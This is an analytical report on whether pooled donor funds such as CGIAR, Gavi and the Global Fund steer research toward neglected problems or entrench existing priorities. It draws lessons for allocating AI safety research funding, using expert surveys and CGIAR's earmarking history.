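# Do pooled international funds change what gets studied? Evidence from agriculture and health, and what it implies for AI safety research

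## What a pooled research fund is, and two arguments about its effects

In a pooled research fund, several donors (governments, foundations, development banks or companies) pay into a common account, agree on its purpose, and have a board or council divide the money among research programmes or projects. Agricultural research for poorer countries is partly funded this way, and two large global health funds use a similar arrangement to buy vaccines and medicines. Governments, foundations and companies have also begun to jointly fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It is an open question whether pooled funds move research toward problems that other funders neglect, or mostly support more of what their donors and the donors' experts already favour.

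A donor who makes grants alone picks the subject, the reviewers and the deadline, and can change all of them without asking anyone. Because each such donor sets its own priorities and none is responsible for the whole, they may all fund the same popular subject and neglect another. Donors who coordinate try to avoid this by sharing plans and perhaps dividing up subjects, but each still makes its own grants. More than 40 aid donors and international financial institutions belong to one informal network of this sort, according to the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A member of a network can ignore what the others want and lose little, whereas a donor to a pooled fund has already given its money by the time it loses a vote on how to spend it.

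How much control a donor gives up depends on the instructions attached to its money. Core funding is money given without instructions on which project, centre or theme it must support. Earmarking is a donor's instruction that its contribution go to a named theme, place or project. Earmarked money can sit in the same account as core funding without being subject to the joint decision, so the size of a fund's account may be a poor measure of how much money is pooled.

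### CGIAR, Gavi and the Global Fund

CGIAR, formerly the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, was founded in 1971. Its research centres work on food, land and water, mainly for developing countries, and it is the only one of the three funds that is mainly a research body. Its Trust Fund has three channels, called windows. Window 1 money is unrestricted, and funders allocate it collectively. In Window 2 each funder picks a programme from a portfolio they have all approved, and in Window 3 each funder defines its own project. Only Window 1 fully meets the definition of a pool. The CGIAR (2021) glossary defines bilateral money as money that goes directly from a funder to a centre without entering the Trust Fund.

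For 2026, CGIAR (2025) expected US$201.7 million of new money in Windows 1 and 2, including US$104.1 million of unearmarked Window 1 money for the research portfolio. It also expected US$9.7 million from a 2% charge on Window 3 and bilateral funding, which implies about US$485 million of such funding. On these figures, funders decide together how to spend roughly 15% of the total. They do so in the CGIAR Council, where groups of developing countries hold five of the 24 voting seats and funders hold most of the rest. The attendance list in CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation.

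Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, began in 2000 to widen access to immunisation in poor countries. Direct contributions from governments, foundations and companies supply 77% of its income, and the rest comes from financial devices such as bonds backed by donors' long-term pledges, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses multilateral organisations. The Gates Foundation was by far the largest source in Gavi's early years. *Who pays for cooperation in global health?* (Clinton and Sridhar, 2017) puts its share at US$2.1 billion of the US$8.3 billion that donors gave directly up to the end of 2013. Gavi's board has 28 seats, with 18 for representatives of institutions and constituencies, nine for independent individuals and one for the chief executive. The United Nations children's agency UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have permanent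 seats.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, pays for the prevention and treatment of those three diseases. It raises voluntary contributions in "replenishment" rounds, normally every three years. In February, the Global Fund (2026) announced US$12.64 billion in pledges for the eighth round, which had a target of US$18 billion. About a third of all its money has come from the United States (Devex, *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). Votes are spread more evenly, with donors and "implementers" (the countries and groups that receive or use the grants) each holding ten of the 20 voting seats on the board, which approves all funding decisions.

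Gavi and the Global Fund mainly buy and deliver health products. Their records are useful for studying how donors share control of a pooled fund, but bear on research only indirectly, for instance when the prospect of a large purchase gives a manufacturer a reason to develop a vaccine.

### Where money shapes an agenda

A fund can influence what researchers study at four points: its mandate, its priorities and calls, the choice among applications, and renewal.

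The mandate determines what the fund may pay for. *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?* (Sridhar, 2012) contrasts WHO's purpose, the highest possible level of health for everyone, with the narrow, problem-based mandates of Gavi and the Global Fund. Donors who want work on one disease can found an institution for it instead of arguing for it inside an older one. The mandate then limits every later decision, including those made by board members who would have chosen a different mandate.

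The fund sets priorities within its mandate, often through a themed call, which invites researchers to apply for grants on a subject the fund has chosen. Researchers see the call before they write their proposals, so it can draw in people who had never considered the subject, but applicants can also learn from it which words to use. CGIAR works mostly through standing programmes, so the equivalent step there is the Council's approval of a research portfolio and a budget for each programme.

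The fund then has to choose which proposals to support. Two panels can fund quite different research from the same call if one gives more weight to an applicant's record and the other to the novelty of the idea. At CGIAR, an independent scientific council reviewed the current programmes and concluded in August 2025 that the portfolio should go ahead. Such a review can correct donors' enthusiasms, but it also gives established specialists a say over which newcomers get funded.

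Both research groups and the pooled fund that supports them need to renew their funding. A group whose grant ends in three years will want results that reviewers can recognise by then. The fund, in turn, has to ask its donors for more money. Gavi and the Global Fund both explicitly tie replenishment to performance, as Sridhar noted, so they must show results to attract money.

A donor can also make renewed funding conditional on policy changes. In January 2026 a Gavi spokesperson said the United States was off the board because it had not pledged, since donors allocate their seats according to financial commitments (Ravelo, 2026, in *Scoop*). In July the US government released US$600 million that it had withheld, after Gavi committed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative. Many studies have found no safety problem with the preservative, according to the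 Reuters story published by KSL, *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. The dispute was about vaccine purchases, but a donor to a research fund could also withhold money to change what the fund studies.

### AI safety research and its funders

AI safety research is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes making systems act as their developers and users intend (alignment), evaluating what they can do, securing them against theft and misuse, and studying how systems behave when many of them interact. Four kinds of funder pay for it. Companies that build AI systems employ their own safety researchers and give some grants to outsiders. Governments run specialised institutes and fund universities through research councils. Philanthropic foundations support non-profit groups, academics and people entering the field. A few joint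 programmes combine money from several of these sources. The funders' interests differ. A company, for example, has a stronger commercial reason to make its own product reliable than to study harms that would fall on everybody or that involve its competitors' systems.

### The steering argument

The argument that pooling moves research toward neglected problems has four premises. In this report, a neglected problem is one that gets less research than its importance and the chance of progress would justify.

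1. Some important problems are neglected, and the people who run a fund can identify them.
2. The pool's decision rule sends money to those problems.
3. Researchers follow the money.
4. Other funders do not withdraw by the same amount.

All four have to hold. A fund can correctly identify a neglected problem and still fail to pay for work on it, because it divides its money on some other basis. In 2026, for example, CGIAR aims to fund its science programmes in line with each one's projected share of the portfolio's impact in 2040. Whether such a rule directs money to neglected work depends on how the projection treats subjects that others already support.

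Members of CGIAR's Council made a version of this argument in June 2026, when they agreed that setting priorities requires flexible funding. The reasoning is sound to a point, since a council cannot redirect earmarked money. But CGIAR's funders were on course to earmark 46% of that year's new Window 1 and 2 money, so their conduct supports the argument less strongly than the Council members' statement does.

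People are often more confident that researchers follow the money than the evidence warrants. Sridhar wrote that the priorities of funding bodies largely dictate which diseases are studied, and quoted a former health minister who complained that "everyone is chasing the money". But the figures in her essay cover spending by WHO and the World Bank, not what any scientist worked on before and after a change in funding.

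The last premise concerns displacement, which happens when other funders withdraw their money from a problem because the pool now pays for it. A foundation that has supported a small subject for years may reasonably decide, once a large fund starts supporting it, that its own money would do more good elsewhere. If other funders decide the same, the subject gains little.

### The entrenchment argument

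The opposing case is that pooling strengthens existing preferences. It has three premises.

1. The largest payers set the priorities.
2. Joint decisions favour what most people already endorse.
3. One large fund reduces variety across the field.

WHO's accounts suggest that donors' instructions change where money goes. Its member states decide together how to spend its regular budget, while individual donors decide what their voluntary contributions are for. In 2008–09, by Sridhar's figures, 25% of the regular budget went to infectious disease, 8% to non-communicable disease and about 4.7% to injuries, which she judged roughly in line with the burden of disease. Of the voluntary money, 60% went to infectious disease, 3.9% to non-communicable disease and 3.4% to injuries. The jointly decided money matched need better, which is a point in favour of pooling. The entrenchment argument also requires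 that large contributors keep their influence after giving up the right to earmark. They might do so through board seats, informal contact or threats not to renew their funding.

An invented example shows how joint decisions could favour the familiar. Five donors score two proposals on a ten-point scale. The conventional proposal gets 7 from each of them. The unconventional one gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2, an average of 6.8. If the donors pool their money for a single grant and go by the average, they fund the conventional proposal. If each had acted alone, three would have backed the unconventional proposal and two the conventional one, so both would have received money. The result depends on how the pool is set up. A pool with money for two grants, or one that let any member champion a proposal, would also have funded both.

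Domination by a large donor and drift toward consensus are different faults. Drift toward consensus makes a fund more conventional, while a dominant donor with unusual tastes may make it less so. Both reduce the variety of research that gets funded, and the loss is larger where the pool replaces separate funders than where it adds to them. A fund can steer or narrow a field only if researchers change their subjects to suit its calls for proposals.

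Both arguments can be true. A fund could double the number of people working on a neglected disease and put nearly all of them on the same kind of drug.

### What evidence of a shift would have to show

A fund changed what researchers study if they would have studied different things had the donors never created it. Nobody can observe that alternative, called the counterfactual, and a list of grants describes only what did happen.

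Suppose a fund spends US$30 million on a problem that few others support. Its donors, had they kept their money, would have spent US$12 million of it on the same problem. Outside funders, seeing the new grants, withdraw US$5 million. The change in spending is then

G − C − W = 30 − 12 − 5 = US$13 million,

where G is what the fund spends on the problem, C is what its contributors would have spent there anyway, and W is what other funders withdraw. An annual report will usually give G. The steering argument is about the US$13 million, and with larger values of C and W the figure could be zero or negative. Even US$13 million is a sum of money and not yet a change in research. Some applicants will have relabelled work that they would have done anyway, describing it in the terms of the new call.

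The same difficulty affects claims about whether a fund raises more money overall. CGIAR's annual spending grew by 68% after its donors set up a common fund in 2010, compared with 51% over the preceding five years. But in a discussion paper on the fund's first five years, CGIAR (2016) acknowledged that it had "no counterfactual evidence" that the fund caused the increase. The paper's author had an incentive to credit the fund, having been executive secretary of the council that ran it.

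Evidence of donor influence should be interpreted with the same care. Clinton and Sridhar compared the US government's published comments on the Global Fund's first 28 board meetings with the board's decisions, and found few disagreements, none of them significant. They suggested two explanations: frequent contact between American officials and the fund, and the fund's dependence on American money. Either may be right, but the record would look the same if the US government had simply agreed with the other members all along.

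Stronger tests compare cases that were alike until the fund treated them differently. One test follows applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant to see whether the two groups go on to study different subjects. This shows whether grants change what individual researchers study, but it can miss displacement, which happens among funders. Testing for displacement requires data on spending from every source, before and after the fund opened, on both the problem it chose and similar problems it considered but passed over. If spending on the chosen problem was already rising faster before the fund opened, the whole difference cannot be attributed to the fund.

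Testing for entrenchment also means comparing how many distinct approaches researchers across the whole field pursue with the fund and how many they would pursue without it. A fund that backs five popular approaches has not narrowed the field if its donors would have backed the same five separately.

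## What makes a research problem neglected

The steering argument assumes that some important problems are neglected and that the people who run a fund can identify them. A shortage of researchers does not establish this, since a problem may get little work because nobody can profit from solving it, nobody knows how to start, or the experts who know it best consider it unimportant.

Redirecting money to a neglected research problem is clearly justified only when the problem is neglected because working on it is unprofitable. For example, farmers grow cassava from cuttings of their own plants, so a company that breeds a better variety can sell it to each farmer only about once. Scientists may know how to breed the variety and lack only the funding, which a grant can provide.

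A problem that few people work on is not neglected if it is hopeless or trivial. If nobody knows how to start on a problem, a grant may pay for a few exploratory projects, and one of them could find a way to start, but ten times the money will not necessarily produce ten times the progress. If experts have judged a problem unimportant, they may be right, so the fund would need evidence from another source to justify overruling them.

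In *Quantitative Analysis to Inform Priorities for International Agricultural Research*, Fuglie, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) draw similar distinctions through three questions for agricultural donors. The first two, taken from the economist Vernon Ruttan, are how likely the research is to succeed and what success would be worth to society. They added a third, whether the work needs a public international body or whether companies and national institutes would do it anyway. Ruttan wanted different people to answer his two questions. He trusted scientists at the forefront of a field to judge the chance of success, but thought their intuitions about social value were no better than a planner's intuitions about the science.

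Outsiders can't easily tell why a research problem is neglected. Fuglie and colleagues cite a review of nearly 150 studies that estimated the cumulative benefits of CGIAR's crop technologies since 1960 at US$638 billion for rice and US$0.3 billion for bananas and plantains. They note that where evidence of benefit is thin, donors may have invested little (perhaps because scientists expected to fail), the research may have failed, or nobody may have gone to the fields to check. A donor who sees only the banana figure cannot know whether to invest more or stay away.

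### The parity model

Agricultural economists have a simple standard for how much research a crop should get. The parity (or congruence) model compares a crop's share of research spending with its share of the value of farm production. A crop that makes up 10% of that value but receives 2% of the spending is under-researched by this standard. Fuglie and colleagues recommend starting from parity and giving clear reasons for any departure from it. They suggest that parity could also help like-minded donors agree on how to divide pooled money.

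A 1% rise in yield is worth more on a more valuable crop, but each extra dollar spent on the same crop achieves less than the one before. Suppose that every doubling of a research budget adds the same percentage to yield, whatever the crop. The benefit of one more dollar is then proportional to V/R, where V is the crop's annual value and R is its research budget. A donor gets the most from a fixed sum when V/R is equal for all crops, which happens when each crop's share of the budget equals its share of the total value. If scientists can improve one crop much more cheaply than another, the assumption about yields fails, and matching budget shares to value shares no longer gives the best division.

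The table divides US$100 million among wheat, maize and cassava, as if they were the only crops. The production values come from Fuglie and colleagues and cover 103 low- and middle-income countries.

| Crop | Production value (billion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power) | Parity budget (US$ million) | Poverty-weighted value (billion dollars) | Poverty-weighted budget (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
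| Wheat | 51.2 | 37.8 | 7.4 | 25.6 |
| Maize | 45.2 | 33.4 | 8.3 | 28.8 |
| Cassava | 39.0 | 28.8 | 13.2 | 45.6 |

To weight for poverty, Fuglie and colleagues multiplied the value of each crop in each country by the proportion of that country's people living on less than US$1.90 a day, then added up the results. This moves cassava from last place to first, because so much of it grows in African countries with high poverty rates. If a donor were spending US$15 million of the US$100 million on cassava, the shortfall would be about US$14 million under plain parity and US$31 million under the weighted version. Because the weights are national poverty rates, a crop that only prosperous farmers grow still counts heavily if they live in a poor country.

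Changing the objective can matter even more. Fuglie and colleagues simulated a 25% rise in yields by 2030 for one group of commodities at a time. Higher yields of fruit and vegetables added US$685 billion to incomes, about twice as much as higher yields of cereals. But higher cereal yields reduced the number of people at risk of hunger by 160 million, compared with 38 million for fruit and vegetables. Fruit and vegetables therefore look badly under-researched to a donor who wants growth, but much less so to one who wants to end hunger. The members of a pooled fund have to agree on an objective before they can say which research is neglected.

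Parity is also a standard for the total research on a crop from all funders. A fund that divided only its own budget this way could leave the total as uneven as before, so some favour a gap-filling rule. For the same reason, one organisation's record is limited evidence of what is neglected. *Aligning vision and reality in publicly funded agricultural research for development* (Thornton, Dijkman and colleagues, 2022) compared 22,565 papers by CGIAR scientists, published from 2010 to early 2020, with poverty and nutrition in the countries the papers covered. CGIAR published much more on countries with many rural poor people and high rates of child stunting, with several exceptions. However, on average, 30% of the calories in national diets came from foods outside CGIAR's commodity focus, such as fruit and vegetables.

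These results are only a rough guide. More than half of the papers named no country in their title or keywords, so Thornton and colleagues assigned papers without a country or crop according to the pattern of each centre's other work. Several of these researchers also worked for CGIAR. The 30% is a gap in CGIAR's coverage, and those foods are neglected worldwide only if nobody else is studying them enough.

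### Research effort and disease burden

In health, researchers measure need by the burden of disease, usually in disability-adjusted life years. These combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health, adjusted for severity. Market value would be a poor measure of need because the sickest people can often buy the least medicine.

*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared World Health Organization estimates of the burden of 111 conditions with the number of articles on each in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Across the world, conditions with a heavier burden had slightly fewer articles. Within individual countries, however, clinical trials closely followed the local burden. Rich countries produce most medical research, so scientists who respond sensibly to their own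 patients' needs can collectively neglect the diseases of poor countries. National funders have little reason to correct this neglect, which makes it a good case for an international pool.

Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* and also found that research concentrated on the needs of high-income countries, especially research by industry. This fits the explanation that nobody profits from treating the poor. But they also found relatively little research on diseases that burden rich and poor countries about equally. A lack of paying patients does not easily explain that result, and scientific difficulty or professional fashion may explain it better.

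Disease burden has its own faults as a guide to spending. It measures the harm that remains after existing treatment, so a disease that a vaccine holds in check will score low even if the vaccine is losing its effect. It also doesn't show whether scientists have anything promising to try. A large mismatch between burden and research is a reason to look for the cause, because the cause determines whether money would help.

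### What could take the place of disease burden in AI safety

Disease burden measures harm that has already happened, but much AI safety research aims to prevent severe harms that have not, so any measure of need in AI safety has to include a forecast. Recorded accidents and misuse would provide some data, but a ranking based on them would favour the problems of today's systems over those of more capable ones.

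Expert estimates of risk are one candidate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports experts' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers collected the estimates, which cover 2025 to 2030, over several rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method. The experts considered two scenarios, one in which organisations carried on as before and one in which they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even with the precautions, the experts put the likelihood above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

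Turning such figures into a research budget would be difficult. A funder would have to combine each probability with the size of the harm, and a small error in a guess about an unprecedented event could outweigh everything else. Risks also do not match research problems one to one. Money for cassava research goes to people who work on cassava, but a better way of detecting deception by AI systems might reduce several of the 24 risks. Technical projects may do little about others, such as the centralisation of power.

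The other half of the comparison, how much work each problem already gets, is easier to measure. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, but a grants database will miss what companies spend on their own safety teams. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted publications and found that the field was growing fast but was still a very small part of AI research. That may mean the whole field is neglected, but it does not help a fund choose between subjects within it.

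Training programmes give an earlier indication of where the field is going. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) counts projects and mentors' research streams by theme, using the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp), to study which themes the field was directing new researchers towards. These counts record what mentors want to supervise. A theme may be rare because mentors think it unimportant, because they cannot see a project that a newcomer could finish, or because nobody will fund it. The counts were supposed to help separate these three explanations, but they cannot do so on their own.

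People inside a field can sometimes see that it has become lopsided without any outside measure. After MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, its organisers planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in their research portfolio, as they explained in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. (Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model.)

Any such snapshot may also be taken at an unrepresentative moment. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which maps 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, concludes that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to lag the other by years. If so, a subject with many researchers and little money may be about to receive funding, and a new pool could arrive at the same time as other funders.

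### Asking experts to rank the field

The most detailed attempt to rank AI safety research directly is *Expert Survey* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

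Participants chose the categories they knew about and rated areas within them from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or US$10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra US$10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

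The highest-scoring area was forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow. It was rated 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which multiply to a score of 21.25. Next came tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22) and tests for deception and similar behaviour (20.19). Monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) scored 19.70. Every area on interactions between multiple AI systems ranked in the top 30, while the theory of how deep learning works ranked near the bottom.

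The exact order of the areas means very little. There were 546 assessments, about five per area, and only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have fallen to sixth. The broader preference for evaluation and monitoring over theory is more credible because it appears across many areas. But it partly reflects how the question was framed, since two years and US$10 million suit building a test better than developing a theory.

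Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that such work probably needs larger, multi-year programmes. If so, the low tractability scores reflect the size of the budget in the question rather than a lack of ideas, and a pooled fund could help by paying for programmes too large for any one donor.

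*Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Irregular, an AI security company, worked with the research organisation RAND and consulted more than 20 experts from AI companies, the wider industry, government and academia. They ranked priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective were basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and incident-response practices. The most important tended to need deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions, and many were among the hardest to carry out. Irregular sells services in the field it was ranking, so its findings only modestly support the earlier survey.

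### Does an expert ranking repeat the consensus?

The main objection to these rankings is that they reflect the consensus they are meant to correct. People become experts on AI safety partly by working on what the field rewards, so when asked what deserves more money, they may list what they already work on.

The design of the 2025 survey partly supports this objection. O'Brien and colleagues drew their initial list of areas from recent literature, particularly one review of the field, and revised it with about 15 experts. They then invited mainly researchers who had written leading papers in each area. Someone who had left the field because nobody would fund an unusual idea was unlikely to be invited. O'Brien and colleagues also left 29 areas out of the main ranking because fewer than three people had rated them. Areas with few specialists are the most likely to have too few raters, so the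 method may be least reliable for the most neglected areas.

Responses were anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check whether participants favoured their own subjects. Of the 53 participants, 52 gave at least one area an above-average score of 4 or more for both importance and tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues took this as a strong signal for funders, but the same result would appear if specialists simply thought well of their own specialities.

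AI companies, non-profits and government institutes were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, which was among the top-ranked work. O'Brien and colleagues still judged this work underfunded for its importance, but they did not compare spending across the 105 areas. Their direct evidence was that five of the 31 participants who prioritised it named a lack of funding for talented people as the main bottleneck. Rankings can also reinforce themselves. If a government followed the ranking, it would train more specialists in the top-ranked areas, and they would be the experts in the next survey. IAPS cited its survey when advising the US government on a national plan for AI research.

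One reply is that experts do not always work on what they think matters most. A researcher may believe that protecting AI models from theft is vital and still study interpretability, because that is where the jobs are. Comparing experts' survey ratings with a separate count of people or money can reveal this kind of neglect. A fund could then pay for the neglected work without overruling the experts, since they already endorse it. This is the most convincing reply, and it applies best to problems that lack funding because nobody profits from solving them.

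Another reply, following Ruttan, is to divide up the questions, so that AI researchers judge what is feasible and other people judge what is important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the views of 111 national security experts on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. A panel like this can notice dangers that computer scientists underrate, but it has its own professional outlook. Its sponsors may have one too. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI safety research, supported this project. Using several panels with different biases is probably safer than looking for an unbiased one.

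A fund could also look at how much experts disagree about an area instead of at their average rating. O'Brien and colleagues found the most agreement about evaluation and monitoring, and the least about putting safety mechanisms into practice, including hardware security. An area that half the experts rate 5 and half rate 2 has an unimpressive average, but it may deserve a small grant to find out who is right. This approach would require reviewers to tolerate more risk than critics of expert review believe they do. It would also require far more than three or four ratings for each area.

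None of this helps with problems missing from the list. Participants in the 2025 survey suggested 16 research directions that the 105 areas did not include. Nobody rated them, so a fund that followed the ranking would never reach them.

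## Shared and earmarked money: the record of CGIAR

CGIAR's donors have argued for decades about how much of their money to earmark. Until 2010 they had no common fund. CGIAR was not a legal entity, and its independent research centres (16 by 2001) raised money from a group of donors. Its early record is therefore mostly about earmarking and one large donor's attempt to make up for the others' choices.

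### The shift of the 1990s

The main source on this period is the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), an evaluation by a department that reports directly to the Bank's board. Between 1992 and 2001, the earmarked share of CGIAR's funding rose from 36% to 57%. Over the same years, the centres' spending on research to raise farm productivity, such as crop breeding, fell by 6.5% a year after inflation. Spending on policy research and on protecting the environment rose by 3.1% a year, even though total funding fell by 1.8% a year.

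The table shows these rates compounded over nine years. The figures for earmarked and core funding follow from the fall in total funding and the change in each type's share.

| | Change per year, after inflation | Change from 1992 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | −1.8% | −15% |
| Core funding | −6.0% | −43% |
| Productivity research | −6.5% | −45% |
| Earmarked funding | +3.3% | +34% |
| Policy and environmental research | +3.1% | +32% |

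Productivity research shrank at almost exactly the same rate as core funding, while policy and environmental research grew at almost exactly the same rate as earmarked funding. This may be because core funding paid for breeding and earmarked funding paid for the rest, but the match could also be a coincidence. Ruling that out would require accounts showing which money paid for which research.

The World Bank evaluators considered the shift a loss. Studies of CGIAR's crop breeding had found annual returns of 40% to 78%, while hardly anyone had measured the effects of its newer natural-resource research. Those returns are a reason to value the breeding, but they don't show that the newer research was worth less.

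The centres' gene banks provide stronger evidence. They held about 600,000 samples of crops and related plants, which breeders everywhere could use. Donors did not want to pay the running costs, and an unknown amount of the material had deteriorated. The centres paid those costs from core funding, about 60% of which came from the World Bank, the United States and Japan. In 2001 the Bank earmarked none of its contribution, while Canada and the Netherlands each earmarked 31%, the United States 43%, Germany 82%, the United Kingdom 95% and the European Commission 96%.

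### From filling gaps to matching grants

By the time of the evaluation, the Bank was giving CGIAR about US$50 million a year, and the rule for dividing the money had changed. Until the early 1990s the Bank acted as "donor of last resort". The Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of independent scientists, recommended how much each centre and programme should receive. Other donors chose what to support, and the Bank then paid where their contributions fell short of the committee's priorities. The scientists could therefore get money for a programme that no other donor liked.

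In 1993–94 several important donors unexpectedly cut their contributions. The Bank responded by switching to a rule that matched what the centres raised from other donors, "whether in support of System-wide priorities or not". The Bank still earmarked nothing, but its core money now reinforced other donors' choices, including their earmarks. It thus gave up much of the influence that core funding is supposed to provide.

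Ismail Serageldin, then CGIAR's chairman, also widened the "agreed research agenda", which had consisted largely of research with international benefits. Partly to encourage the centres to raise more money, he added projects that donors would fund but that the scientific advisers had considered less important.

The advisers lost influence as a result. In a survey for the evaluation, 67% of respondents thought the committee's role in setting priorities had declined, although only a third of the 235 people contacted replied. CGIAR then began turning the committee into a Science Council, which the evaluators expected to judge the quality of research but have little say over budgets. When CGIAR launched a set of large "Challenge Programs", some donors announced big contributions before the scientific review took place.

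Matching can be defended because it rewarded donors for giving when CGIAR badly needed money, and the evaluators acknowledged that the reforms of the mid-1990s had stabilised its finances. Officials in donor agencies also felt more attached to research they had helped to choose. Nobody knows how much those donors would have given if the Bank had kept the old rule.

Three outside advisers to the evaluation, Hayami, Lipton and Mule, were more critical. In *OED's Advisory Committee Report*, they described a "tragedy of the commons" in which each donor earmarked money for its own aims and each centre pursued that money, together damaging a strategy that would have served them all better. They named earmarking as a major cause of almost all of CGIAR's main problems. They proposed that donors give up direct control in return for stronger scientific oversight and regular evaluations, and that centres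 give up lobbying donors in return for freedom to follow promising research.

The same advisers mentioned that before CGIAR existed, independent centres that raised their own money had produced "splendid results", notably the rice institute in the Philippines and the maize and wheat centre in Mexico. This weakens the advisers' case, since a central strategy was evidently not necessary for success, at least when there were few centres and excellent scientists ran them.

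### Other explanations for the shift

The evaluators only partly blamed the funding rules. High-yielding crop varieties had spread across much of the developing world during the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s. By the 1990s, many people in donor countries believed that the Green Revolution had favoured rich farmers and harmed the environment, which made breeding research hard to defend there. Environmental campaigners were also gaining influence, especially around the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro.

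Some of the pressure came from real needs. The new farming methods had strained soils and water, and the evaluators thought CGIAR was right to respond. Many developing countries had also invested too little in their own agricultural research, so donors asked the international centres to do local work that national institutes would normally have done.

Biotechnology and crop patents troubled some donors' supporters at home. CGIAR made decisions by consensus, and its leaders avoided a quarrel by not fully exploring what biotechnology could mean for its research. In this case, the need for agreement limited work on a promising subject, as the entrenchment argument predicts.

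The book-length edition of the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* cautions that the money that went to policy and environmental work might never have gone to breeding research. If a donor was willing to fund only forest research, for example, its earmark did not reduce funding for wheat research.

In their formal response to the evaluation, the Bank's managers agreed that earmarking had diverted some centres from their main research. But they thought the charge that CGIAR had become "less focused" might be too sweeping. They pointed out that CGIAR had added natural resources to its strategy 12 to 15 years earlier, after several outside expert panels had urged it to, and with the full support of donors and the countries it served. The managers were defending an organisation that a Bank vice-president chaired, but by their dates, the change of strategy came before the Bank's switch to matching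 and well before 1998, when most of the rise in earmarking began.

A committee of the Bank's executive directors also pointed out that CGIAR's accounts treated a requirement to spend money in Africa as a restriction, although such a requirement might fit what poor countries needed. The share of money that donors earmark is therefore a poor measure of how much they distort the research.

The evaluators had their own views about what CGIAR was for. Uma Lele, who led the evaluation, had served on the Technical Advisory Committee from 1993 to 1995. In the evaluators' survey, 68% of respondents agreed that crop and livestock genetics was CGIAR's core strength, but only 38% wanted it to concentrate mainly on that work, and 55% did not. Evidently, many people who knew CGIAR well wanted a broader agenda, regardless of what donors were doing.

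### A common fund with three windows

A reform that began in 2008 grouped much of CGIAR's research into large programmes involving several centres, and a trust fund followed in 2010. The fund's windows range from shared money in Window 1 to each donor's own projects in Window 3, and donors could still make bilateral grants outside the fund. The fund therefore made earmarks easier to see and classify but did not end them.

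CGIAR tried to encourage pooling by rewarding it with votes. Under rules described in an advisory panel's report (CGIAR, 2023), a funder needed weighted contributions averaging at least US$10 million a year to be eligible for a seat on the governing council. Each dollar in Window 1 counted as three, each dollar in Window 2 as two, and all other money at face value. A donor could therefore qualify with about US$3.4 million a year of fully shared money. A donor that gave US$10 million a year to its own projects and nothing to the pool could also qualify, and then help decide how to spend other donors' shared money.

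For 2022, CGIAR (2021) drafted a procedure that closed Window 2 and put all pooled contributions into Window 1. CGIAR preferred that donors leave this money available to the whole portfolio, but they could still designate some or all of it for particular research initiatives. CGIAR honored designations in the order donors committed the money. If earlier donors had already filled an initiative's budget, a later donor had to use its second choice.

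So a large Window 1 in those years did not mean much core funding. In its budget for 2025, CGIAR (2024) reopened Window 2 for earmarked contributions and reserved Window 1 mainly for untied money. Window 1 received US$230.9 million in 2024, and CGIAR later forecast about US$150 million for 2025. Part of this apparent drop in shared funding is earmarked money moving back to Window 2.

The 2025 rules also let donors earmark money for an "area of work" within a programme. A donor could earmark at most half of its money in the two windows this way, and had to give the rest to a whole programme or leave it untied. CGIAR exempted gene banks from the limit.

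### Who set the priorities of One CGIAR

The 2022 changes were part of One CGIAR, a reform meant to bring the centres closer together and increase the share of pooled money. A more unified organisation needs someone to set its priorities, and many of CGIAR's partners felt they had little say in setting them.

In 2022 CGIAR appointed a panel, with Uma Lele as one of its two conveners, to advise it on relations with partners in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. The panel sent a questionnaire to about 1,000 people and received almost 250 replies. Among respondents, 85% of those who worked for or governed CGIAR and 78% of donors said they had been asked for advice on the reform, compared with 42% of current research partners and officials of countries that hosted a centre, and 30% of other potential partners, such as farmers' organisations and universities.

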